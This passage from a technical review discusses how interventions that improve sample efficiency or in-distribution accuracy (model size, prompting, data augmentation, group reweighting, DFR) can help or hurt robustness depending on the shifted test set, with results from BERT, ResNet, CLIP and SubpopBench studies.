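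Someone who replaces BERT Base with BERT Large and keeps all the labelled sentences therefore loses no accuracy on IMDb. But if they use the larger model's sample efficiency to label fewer sentences, and stop when it matches BERT Base's accuracy on SST-2, its accuracy on IMDb will be lower than BERT Base's.

An earlier study provides exact accuracies for the same pair. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained models on each of the two datasets and tested them on both. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

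| Model | Trained on SST-2, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

When trained on SST-2, BERT Large again improved on both test sets, beating BERT Base by 1.7 points on SST-2 but only 0.8 points on IMDb. When trained on IMDb, it gained about one point on both. Liu and colleagues also found that larger models were more robust when trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2. Increasing model size therefore raised effective robustness for models trained on IMDb and lowered it for models trained on SST-2. This fits the length explanation, since a model trained on whole reviews does not face longer inputs on SST-2 than it saw in training.

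The two datasets differ in more than length. Hendrycks and colleagues describe SST-2 as short reviews by experts and IMDb as full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. According to *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022), IMDb labels reviews with scores of 4 or less out of 10 as negative and those with 7 or more as positive, and leaves out those in between. Human annotators labeled SST-2. The published paper by Liu and colleagues includes no experiment that changes only length, such as a test on single sentences from IMDb reviews. Their explanation is probably right, but other differences could account for part of the result.

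A larger model can also score lower than a smaller one on shifted data. Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on STS-B, where the task is to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. The measure is the correlation between the model's scores and the correct ones, multiplied by 100. After training on news headlines, BERT Large scored higher than BERT Base on in-distribution data (88.3 against 87.0) but lower on sentence pairs from another news collection (63.6 against 69.9). When both models trained on image captions and were tested on video captions, BERT Large was ahead by a point. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, so chance may explain part of the six-point gap on news.

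### Other pairs that differ from the average

Prompt-based fine-tuning raised average robustness over the shifted inference sets, but it had no effect on robustness for models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI. These models needed fewer MNLI examples to reach a given ID accuracy, but at equal ID accuracy they did no better on SNLI than models with standard fine-tuning. In the 2022 version, zero-shot BERT and GPT-3 followed the same trend on this pair. Liu and colleagues do not explain why SNLI differs from the average.

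The first version offers an explanation for models trained on SNLI and tested on HANS. Prompt-based fine-tuning with 192 examples and standard fine-tuning with 500 both gave about 68% accuracy on SNLI and close to 50% on HANS. Liu and colleagues infer that the prompted model needs fewer examples because it learns the word-overlap shortcut from fewer examples. This is a problem for the idea that less ID data means fewer shortcuts, because a more efficient model will learn a shortcut from fewer examples if the shortcut is easy to learn and most of the training pairs support it. Zero-shot models did much better on HANS, but their SNLI accuracy was only slightly above chance.

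Accuracy on HANS also varies a lot between runs. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT models trained on MNLI with different random seeds had similar ID accuracy but widely different accuracy on HANS. A small difference between two methods on HANS is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust, though a difference between near-chance and clearly better accuracy is harder to attribute to the seed.

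For question-answering models trained on SQuAD, more pre-training text barely changed average robustness but improved robustness on BioASQ, the biomedical test set. On NaturalQuestions, however, the 2022 version reported that models pre-trained on 10 million tokens had higher effective robustness than those pre-trained on 100 million or 1 billion. The training set was the same in both cases, so the choice of test set alone changed the direction of the effect.

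The 2022 version includes a fourth intervention that may help explain the BioASQ result. Liu and colleagues compared three models with the same design and number of pre-training steps: BERT Base, pre-trained on books and Wikipedia; SciBERT, on scientific papers; and Legal-BERT, on legal texts. After training on SQuAD, SciBERT was slightly less sample-efficient than BERT Base but much more robust on BioASQ. On NaturalQuestions, which, like SQuAD, uses Wikipedia passages, BERT Base was both more sample-efficient and more robust.

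The same pattern appeared in natural language inference. BERT Base needed fewer MNLI examples than SciBERT, but SciBERT was more robust on MedNLI. Pre-training text that resembles the ID data helps a model learn the task from few examples, while text that resembles the OOD data helps it on the shifted test set. The same text can do both when the ID and OOD data are similar, but when they differ, one model may be more sample-efficient and the other more robust. A larger general collection might help on BioASQ because it contains more of the vocabulary in biomedical passages, but the experiments do not test this.

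Liu and colleagues had 75 comparisons in the first version, counting each intervention on each pair separately. The more sample-efficient models were more robust in 28 of them, about equally robust in 32 and less robust in 15. The comparisons are not independent, since many share a training set or a group of models. Of the four interventions, only changing the source of the pre-training text often reduced robustness. The other three usually increased it or left it unchanged. Losses did occur, but less often than gains.

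Not all of these exceptions are part of the averages. BioASQ is one of the seven test sets in the average for models trained on SQuAD, so the flat average hides a gain there. The average for larger models in sentiment analysis comes from models trained on IMDb and covers only two test sets, SST-2 and Amazon reviews, so it excludes the loss on IMDb after training on SST-2. Results within that average also varied. In the 2022 version, BERT Large was less robust than smaller models on Amazon reviews because its OOD accuracy stopped rising before its ID accuracy did.

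Other language benchmarks show similar variation between tasks. *GLUE-X* (2022) found a linear relationship between overall ID and OOD scores, but an extremely weak one for two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP. A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), describes results on the BOSS benchmark in which the relationship can be a straight line, a line with a bend or a V shape, depending on the task, model size and training length. In the V-shaped case, models with better ID scores do worse OOD over part of the range.

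### Are task-specific decisions necessary?

Liu and colleagues conclude that general methods for improving sample efficiency are unlikely to improve robustness everywhere, and that task-specific decisions may often be necessary for good OOD results. The experiments support the first conclusion well, since a few clear exceptions are enough to refute a universal claim. The second requires evidence that task-specific decisions would do better, but the published experiments test none. For instance, they don't test whether adding some long reviews to SST-2 would improve accuracy on IMDb. The closest evidence is SciBERT's success on biomedical and clinical text in the paper's first version.

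The results for RoBERTa Large also don't rule out a general method. After training on SST-2, it scored 92.8% on IMDb, 2.8 points lower than on SST-2, while BERT Large dropped 5.3 points. Hendrycks and colleagues list RoBERTa's larger amount of pre-training text as one of the main differences between the models. Liu and colleagues found that more pre-training text had little effect on robustness for this pair of datasets, but their largest collection had only 1 billion tokens, against roughly 3 billion for BERT and several times more for RoBERTa, so adding text may still help at larger scales.

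These results may not apply to current models. Nearly all the models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are tiny by 2026 standards, and the largest model they tested was GPT-3. Researchers tested larger models on several shifted test sets in 2025. Today's models can also handle inputs far longer than a film review, so the problem with SST-2 and IMDb may have disappeared. The more general point, that an improvement helps only if it addresses what makes the shifted test set difficult, does not depend on model size.

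Liu and colleagues name two further limitations. They did not test in-context learning or tasks that require the model to write text, such as summarising. Models with little or no fine-tuning might do better on those tasks, because writing text is closer to what language models do in pre-training.

Mosbach and colleagues addressed part of the first gap. They point out that earlier studies often compared in-context learning in very large models with fine-tuning in much smaller ones, so model size could explain the apparent advantage of in-context learning. They used seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each method the same 16 inference examples, drawn from either MNLI or RTE, a smaller dataset. The OOD test was the word-overlap part of HANS.

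In-context learning had no general advantage over fine-tuning when the models were the same size. With RTE examples, fine-tuning gave higher average accuracy on HANS than in-context learning, by 12 points for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 11 points for the 13-billion one. With MNLI examples, the differences were nine and eight points. At 30 billion parameters, the two methods were about equal with either set of examples. With RTE examples, in-context learning with the largest model scored 11 points higher than fine-tuning with the smallest models, so comparing models of different sizes would have made in-context learning seem better. Awadalla and colleagues' finding that in-context learning was more robust on average in question answering therefore does not carry over to every task.

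The effect of more ID data also depended on model size. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on more examples, up to 128, the smallest models improved on ID data but still did poorly on HANS, while larger models improved on both. This is further evidence that training on more ID examples doesn't always make a model rely more on shortcuts.

How robust a model appears also depends on which of the versions saved during training researchers choose. When Mosbach and colleagues chose the version with the best ID accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS, but smaller models could also do well when the choice was based on HANS accuracy. In one test, 50 HANS examples were enough to tell good versions from bad ones. Since Liu and colleagues always chose by ID accuracy, some of the models that looked fragile in their experiments may have had more robust versions earlier or later in training.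 Choosing by OOD accuracy is a very simple task-specific decision, and it requires some labelled examples of the shift in question.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages defined by formal rules. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on the language the models had learned, and the two were almost equal on increasingly different languages. Fine-tuning would therefore have lower effective robustness, but as with larger BERT models on IMDb, this is no reason to avoid it.

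*Contrast Matters* (2026) offers some evidence from three tasks that require written output: translation, turning questions into database queries, and turning sentences in several languages into formal representations. The models learned from inputs that each came with worked examples, and were then tested with examples that ranged from unrelated to nearly identical to the input. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from closely related ones at test time. Those trained with similar examples did worse on inputs without close matches and were more likely to copy an answer from the examples.

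So each training method was better on a different part of the test range, much as the effects of interventions differed between test sets in the work of Liu and colleagues. But *Contrast Matters* also reports that mixing similar and dissimilar examples during training gave good results over the whole range, for four models and eight test sets. Users therefore did not have to choose one method for each task. This mixture worked because the researchers knew in advance how the test inputs would vary and could include that variation in training.

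### Image models trained on few examples

In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) did a similar study with images. They trained models on small parts of ImageNet, iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras) and Camelyon (images of tissue with and without tumours). The smallest training sets had one picture per class for ImageNet, 1,370 pictures for iWildCam and 3,000 for Camelyon. The shifted test sets were five ImageNet variants, wildlife pictures from other cameras and tissue images from another hospital.

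The table gives the OOD accuracy of several pre-trained models, in per cent, averaged over three sizes of training set. Zero-shot CLIP used none of those training pictures. MSN and DINO pre-train on ImageNet's pictures without their labels, and each comes in a small and a base size.

| Model | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, small | 21.5 | 20.0 | 75.7 |
| MSN, base | 22.8 | 19.7 | 78.8 |
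| DINO, small | 19.1 | 19.8 | 85.1 |
| DINO, base | 22.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 |
| CLIP with a trained classifier | 27.5 | 19.1 | 77.3 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.4 | 16.8 | 51.6 |

Of the four MSN and DINO models, a different one comes first on each dataset. On iWildCam they are within half a point of each other, so their order hardly matters. The difference between ImageNet and Camelyon is much larger, with the small DINO model going from worst of the four to best.

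Whether ID examples helped CLIP depended on the dataset. Training a classifier on labelled images lowered its OOD accuracy by 30 points on the ImageNet variants and raised it by almost 26 on Camelyon. On Camelyon, zero-shot CLIP was close to guessing even on ID images, so it had little accuracy to lose. On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP already did well, and a classifier trained on so few images was less accurate than it was, both ID and OOD.

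Singh and colleagues also tested methods designed to improve robustness. WiSE-FT averages the parameters of two versions of a model, one before full fine-tuning (θ₀) and one after it (θ₁):

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α at 0.5, the two versions have equal weight. When they applied this to the base MSN model with the full training sets, OOD accuracy rose by 12.7 points on Camelyon compared with the standard model, but fell by 5.9 on iWildCam and by 0.9 on the ImageNet variants. Effective robustness fell on iWildCam as well, by 3.8 points relative to the curve. On ImageNet it was 6.7 points above the curve despite the small absolute loss. (The curve fits the Camelyon models poorly, with an R² of 0.50, so the absolute change is the better guide there.)

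Singh and colleagues found that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only combination that significantly improved robustness on all three datasets and across different amounts of training data. The language experiments had found no method that worked this broadly. On Camelyon, however, they tried three values of α and kept the one with the best ID accuracy, α = 1, which uses the fine-tuned model alone, without averaging. With small training sets, they report an average OOD accuracy on Camelyon of 87.7% at α = 1 and 60.0% at α = 0.5. The method worked on all three datasets only because they adjusted α for Camelyon, although they needed only ID images to choose the right value.

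## Image augmentation tested on artworks, shopfronts and clothing photographs

Data augmentation is a way to try to make an image model more robust by training it on altered copies of its training images alongside the originals. It requires no new photographs or labels. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested several kinds of augmentation on four new collections of images. One method that helped models recognise paintings and toys made them worse at classifying shopfronts. Another raised scores on some clothing photographs and lowered them on others.

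### What the four collections change

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, so a model trained on ImageNet has seen few renditions. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. It is meant to check ImageNet-C, an older test set that applies 15 artificial corruptions, including blur, noise and fog, to ordinary ImageNet photographs. Taori and colleagues had doubted that gains on such artificial tests carry over to real images.

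The other two collections have their own training sets, and each of their shifted test sets changes only one thing. In StreetView StoreFronts, a model classifies the business in a Google StreetView picture as one of 20 types. The 200,000 training images were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. The shifted sets change the year to 2017 or 2018, the camera to an older one, or the country to France.

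DeepFashion Remixed tests whether a model can identify the items of clothing in a photograph. In its 48,000 training images, the clothes appear at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back, and without zoom. Eight shifted sets each change one of these attributes, for example by showing clothes that appear small or that nobody is wearing.

### How the augmentations work

Style transfer repaints each training photograph in the style of an artwork, which changes its textures but keeps its shapes. The idea comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They showed that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an Indian elephant. When they trained the same network on repainted images, it learned to rely on shape.

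AugMix makes three copies of a training image and puts each through a random chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating it or shifting it sideways. It then blends the three results (x₁, x₂, x₃) with each other and with the original image x:

x_mixed = m × x + (1 − m) × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

The weights are random, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. If m is 0.4 and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new image is 40% original, 30% first copy, 18% second copy and 12% third copy. Long chains of operations can ruin an image, but blended images vary a lot and stay recognisable.

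Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combine this with a penalty for inconsistent predictions. The model classifies the original and two different blends of it, and training minimises

loss = L(p, y) + λ × JS(p, p₁, p₂)

Here L is the usual loss for predicting p when the label is y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average, and is zero when they agree. To keep the test fair, AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as contrast and brightness changes, noise and blur.

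DeepAugment passes each training image through a neural network that outputs another image. It randomly disturbs the network, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign, so the output is a distorted but recognisable copy. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks, one for compressing images and one for raising their resolution, and trained the classifier on the clean images together with the distorted copies from both. Networks with random, untrained weights worked about as well, so the benefit probably comes from the variety of the distortions.

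### Better on artworks, worse on shopfronts

The table gives error rates in per cent. All five models are ResNet-50 networks. Speckle noise, a simpler augmentation, multiplies each pixel by a random factor close to 1.

| Training | ImageNet photographs, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Real Blurry Images | Familiar shopfronts | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
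| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 56.9 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

DeepAugment lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 6.1 points, more than any other single augmentation, but raised the error on French shopfronts by 2.4 points. It raised the error on familiar shopfronts even more, by 3.3 points, so the gap between the two shrank slightly, from 29.5 to 28.6 points. DeepAugment therefore made the model worse at classifying shopfronts in general, without making it more sensitive to the change of country.

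Adversarial training had a similar effect on ImageNet-R. It narrowed the gap in error between photographs and artworks from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because the error rose more on photographs (from 7.9% to 25.1%) than on artworks (from 63.9% to 68.6%).

Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain why DeepAugment hurts accuracy on shopfronts. DeepAugment may distort lettering and other small details that reveal the type of business. AugMix, which distorts images differently, lowered the error on the familiar shopfronts and on all four shifted sets, so not all augmentation hurts accuracy on shopfronts.

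The results come from single training runs, with no error bars. The French test set has 9,788 images, so the choice of images gives the difference between two models a standard error of at most about 0.7 points. A rise of 2.4 points is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of images, but it could partly reflect chance differences between training runs. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks five times with several augmentations, and average error on ImageNet-C varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points or less. If results on shopfronts vary by a similar amount, DeepAugment's loss is probably real, while AugMix's gain of 1.3 points in France is less certain.

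### Opposite effects within one clothing collection

The ImageNet-R and shopfront models differed in both training and test sets, so either could explain the reversal. DeepFashion Remixed avoids this problem because all its test sets share one training set. The scores are mean average precision, which rises as a model ranks correct labels above wrong ones, up to a perfect score of 100.

| Training | Familiar photographs | Average of eight shifted sets | Small items | Large items | Unworn clothes |
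|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.6 | 55.1 | 39.4 | 73.0 | 50.5 |
| Style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 76.5 | 58.4 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 39.4 | 74.8 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 38.3 | 74.5 | 54.6 |
| Pre-training on more ImageNet classes | 80.8 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 73.6 | 63.0 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 80.0 | 57.1 | 40.0 | 75.6 | 57.7 |

Style transfer raised the score on unworn clothes by 7.9 points but lowered it on small items by 1.8 points, even though the same model improved on familiar photographs. A model that relies less on texture may have too little other information to use when an item fills only a small part of the picture, but the study doesn't test this.

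These figures also come from single runs. One of the eight shifted sets has only 480 images, but the published list of sizes is missing a number, so it's unclear which set that is. The gain on unworn clothes is large, and every augmentation Hendrycks and colleagues tried improved that score. The loss on small items is modest, so the evidence for it is weaker.

### Four methods on four test sets

Hendrycks and colleagues summarise their results in a table they call "highly simplified". A plus means there is evidence that the method helps, and a minus means there is no such evidence or there is evidence against it. Self-attention refers to extra layers that help a network relate distant parts of an image. The table omits shopfronts because the researchers could keep each set of StreetView images for only 30 days, so they tested only augmentations on them.

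| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | − |
| Self-attention | + | + | − | − |
| Diverse data augmentation | + | + | + | − |
| Pre-training | + | + | − | − |

Some methods marked with a minus for clothing still improved scores on the shifted sets. Pre-training on about 21,000 ImageNet classes raised the average score on those sets by 3.2 points, but it raised the score on familiar photographs by the same amount, so it added no robustness beyond that general improvement.

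The table also partly supports general methods. Larger models and diverse augmentation each helped on three of the four test sets. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment worked better than using either alone on all three, cutting the error to 53.2% on ImageNet-R and 51.7% on Real Blurry Images. The methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur, which is evidence against Taori and colleagues' doubts about artificial tests, at least for blur.

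Pre-training on more classes helped more than DeepAugment on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Pre-training raised accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4%, while DeepAugment raised it only to 3.5%. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment had helped more, improving accuracy by 6.1 points compared with 1.1 for pre-training.

### Noise, fog and spatial frequency

Some augmentations help with one corruption and hurt with another because they change which parts of an image a model relies on. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by treating each image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes across the picture, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Random noise has far more high-frequency content than a natural photograph, whereas fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

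Yin and colleagues trained models on images with random Gaussian noise and compared them with standard models. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Test images | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, noise training | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
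| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Contrast change | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

Noise training raised accuracy on both kinds of noise by at least 24 points. It lowered accuracy on fog and contrast changes by 9 to 25 points, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than three points. The drops on fog and contrast changes are absolute, much larger than those for clothing, and appeared with both training sets.

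Training on noisy images can make a model less accurate on images with fog or changed contrast because the model learns to ignore fine detail and depend on low frequencies, which fog and contrast changes disturb. Yin and colleagues checked this by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test images. Noise-trained models were much more accurate than standard ones with high-frequency waves, but less accurate with the lowest frequencies. In another experiment, they filtered the high frequencies out of every image before it reached the model. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on images with Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 89.3% and lowered it on fog from 90.0% to 81.9%. Relying on low frequencies was therefore enough to produce the trade-off without noise in training.

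Training a model on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies does not always make it more robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a model on low-frequency noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. In the thickest fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard model. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the content of natural images.

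In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 models, each trained differently, on ordinary images, corrupted images, artistic images and adversarial attacks. Neither a preference for shape over texture nor a preference for certain frequencies predicted results across all the tests, though these preferences may explain particular gains and losses. Models that relied more on shape tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

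### Similarity between training and test distortions

Mintun and colleagues tested a more general explanation, that an augmentation helps with corruptions that look like the images it produces. To measure similarity, they fed images through a trained network and recorded how each alteration changed the network's internal features on average. If f(a) is the average change from one sampled augmentation and f(c) is the average change from a corruption, the distance between the augmentation method and the corruption is

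distance = minₐ ‖f(a) − f(c)‖

Taking the minimum means that only the closest of many sampled augmentations counts. Mintun and colleagues chose it because of an experiment in which they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise, so a few similar examples were enough.

They then trained CIFAR-10 models with 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when the augmentations were closer to the corruption, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6. An augmentation can resemble a corruption even when the two have different names. Overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur, and models trained this way did better on motion blur although their training included no blur operations. AugMix also blends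 shifted copies, so its training images can resemble blurred ones even though it leaves out blur operations.

Mintun and colleagues tested whether gains on ImageNet-C carry over by building a new ImageNet test set from ten different corruptions that were equally hard, on average, for a standard model. DeepAugment improved on that model by 11.5 points on ImageNet-C but by 6.7 on the new set. The improvement fell from 8.9 to 5.3 points for AugMix, from 5.7 to 1.9 for style transfer, and from 8.8 to 1.1 for Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image. The methods still helped on average, and the more varied ones generally kept more of their benefit.

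Style transfer did have opposite effects on individual corruptions in the new set, this time in averages over five training runs. It lowered the error on noise of a single frequency from 79.0% to 69.2%, but raised the error on images with a checkerboard of blanked-out squares from 49.4% to 52.8%.

This account fits most of Hendrycks and colleagues' results. Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment all vary the texture of images, and texture is much of what changes in ImageNet-R. None of them creates French architecture or shop designs. Differences between places also matter beyond shopfronts. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) proposes using accuracy gaps between world regions to measure progress.

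Mintun and colleagues suggest that Hendrycks and colleagues may have disagreed with Taori and colleagues about artificial tests because the two groups used different ones, which resembled their real photographs to different degrees.

Similarity between the training images and the test images is a good guide for simple distortions, but it doesn't cover every way training can help. Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from training images, imitates hidden clothing more directly than style transfer does. Yet on heavily hidden clothes it raised the score only from 41.2 to 42.6, while style transfer reached 43.2. Mintun and colleagues also note that their measure of similarity doesn't explain why style transfer helps on ImageNet-C, since repainted photographs look unlike any of its corruptions.

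The same reasoning applies to pre-training data. Pre-training a larger network on a billion Instagram pictures cut its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not count this as evidence for pre-training in general, because Instagram contains many artworks and cartoons.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) compared two CLIP models, one trained on 57 million web images that were almost all natural photographs, and the other on a set of the same size in which artworks and other renditions replaced 16 million of the photographs. Average accuracy on seven test sets of renditions was 22.0% for the first model and 41.5% for the second. Both scored 36.9% on natural photographs. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions therefore comes from training on renditions, though even the first model learned something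 that carried over to them.

### Broader comparisons and newer models

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, present the strongest case for general methods. They compared 26 methods on 168 train–test pairs, many of which combined several shifts, such as a shortcut in the training data together with colours that appeared only in the test data. They report that methods which helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others, and that simple augmentations, including AugMix, gave the best overall results.

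Their averages, however, show that augmentation could help or hurt depending on whether the model was pre-trained. On three collections of real images (wildlife, satellite and tissue pictures), a small ResNet trained from scratch averaged 53.9% accuracy without augmentation. Each of the four augmentations lowered its score, to 51.2% on average. With ImageNet pre-training, all four helped, raising accuracy from 61.6% to an average of 68.3%. The scores without pre-training are each uncertain by about two points, so the loss is less certain than the gain. On the other five collections, whose shifts were created artificially, augmentation helped on average with or without pre-training.

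Newer vision models also rank differently depending on which distortions are used to test them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar conditions, because web-scale training data already contain blurry and noisy pictures. They created six unusual distortions and tested 58 vision models on them. Across 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changed order.

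Two of the distortions cover much of the image, one with small patches from other photographs and the other with coloured shapes. A large BEiT-v2 model scored 43.8% with the patches and 11.8% with the shapes, while a large CLIP model scored 22.4% and 55.4%. The two models scored within a point of each other on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The patches and shapes hid similar shares of the objects, so the amount covered cannot explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that pre-training with parts of the images masked may help models deal with covered objects. However, BEiT-v2 had such pre-training, and its 11.8% with the shapes was not far above the 6% expected from guessing among 16 classes.

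These models differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one method. Neither study retests DeepAugment on shopfronts or clothing. Li and colleagues included two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are far behind those of late 2026. They did test one method directly, by training a large model on images with the six new distortions. Its accuracy with the patches rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed. They advise against training on the distortions except for analysis, because the distortions then can't be used to test how the model handles ones it has never seen.

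## Methods against shortcuts: the best on one benchmark and nearly the worst on another

Data augmentation changes the training images. Some other methods instead change how much each image counts in training, so that a model gains less from using a shortcut. These methods can raise worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. But in one large set of published scores, the method that came first on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird pictures, came second to last on NICO++, a benchmark of objects in different surroundings.

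### Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++

Waterbirds is a dataset for the bird task described earlier, in which the background is the shortcut. Its makers placed birds from photographs onto pictures of land or water. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, but only 56 show waterbirds on land. A model that gets all 56 wrong loses only about 1.2 percentage points of training accuracy.

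CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the model has to classify each person's hair as blond or not blond. The shortcut here is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

NICO++ has 60 classes of animals, plants and objects, photographed in six settings such as grass, rock and dim light, which makes 360 possible groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, adapted it for SubpopBench, their comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets. They removed from the training set every combination of class and setting with fewer than 75 images, so some combinations appear only in the test set. Waterbirds, by contrast, has at least a few training images of every combination.

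NICO++ also has hardly any shortcut to remove. Yang and colleagues measured how closely the label is tied to the background, gender or setting, using normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.67 for background in Waterbirds, 0.11 for gender in CelebA and 0.04 for setting in NICO++.

### Four ways to stop a model from using a shortcut

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight that is larger for smaller groups:

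w = N / N_g

N is the size of the training set and N_g is the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, the weight is about 86 for a waterbird on land and 1.4 for a landbird on land. Each of the four groups then has the same total weight, so a model that uses only the background gets half of the weighted examples wrong.

Resampling has the same aim but changes how often each image appears in training. If every group appears equally often in 4,795 draws, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land appears about 21 times.

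Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) looks for the model f whose worst group has the smallest average loss:

minimise over f: max over groups g of (average loss of f on g)

During training, the method increases the weight of groups with larger errors. The weights therefore depend on how hard a group is for the current model as well as on the group's size. A small group that the model already classifies well needs no extra weight.

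Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes a model trained in the ordinary way, by ERM, and retrains only its last layer, using a balanced set of images held back from that training. This assumes that the model has learned to recognise the bird as well as the background, and that the last layer merely gives the background too much influence.

Yang and colleagues' results support this assumption for shortcuts. On datasets where a shortcut was the main difficulty, balancing the training of the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while balancing the training of the features lowered it by 0.3. Where the test contained attributes missing from the training data, as in NICO++, each lowered it by 0.4. Rebalancing works by giving more weight to rare examples, so it can't help with attributes that have no examples in the training data.

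### DFR on Waterbirds and NICO++

The table gives some of Yang and colleagues' worst-group accuracies, in per cent, from experiments where the methods could use group labels. LISA blends pairs of training images, such as two waterbirds on different backgrounds, to weaken the link between background and label. Classifier retraining (CRT) resembles DFR but draws its balanced examples from the training set. MMD trains the model to make the distributions of its internal features more alike across groups.

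| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 37.6 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 41.9 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 40.0 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 37.8 |
| DFR | 91.0 | 90.4 | 23.7 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 86.5 | 42.7 |
| CRT | 79.7 | 87.2 | 43.3 |
| MMD | 83.9 | 24.4 | 40.7 |

DFR came first on Waterbirds and CelebA. On NICO++ it scored 13.9 points lower than ERM, and only one method did worse. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, reanalysed these scores and found a negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ and only a mild one between Waterbirds and CelebA.

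Across the 19 methods in Yang and colleagues' tables, scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ are weakly negatively correlated, at about −0.15, but without DFR the correlation is about +0.18. Reweighting and LISA did well on both benchmarks. The scores are evidence that one method's effect changed sign, but not that methods which help on Waterbirds usually hurt on NICO++.

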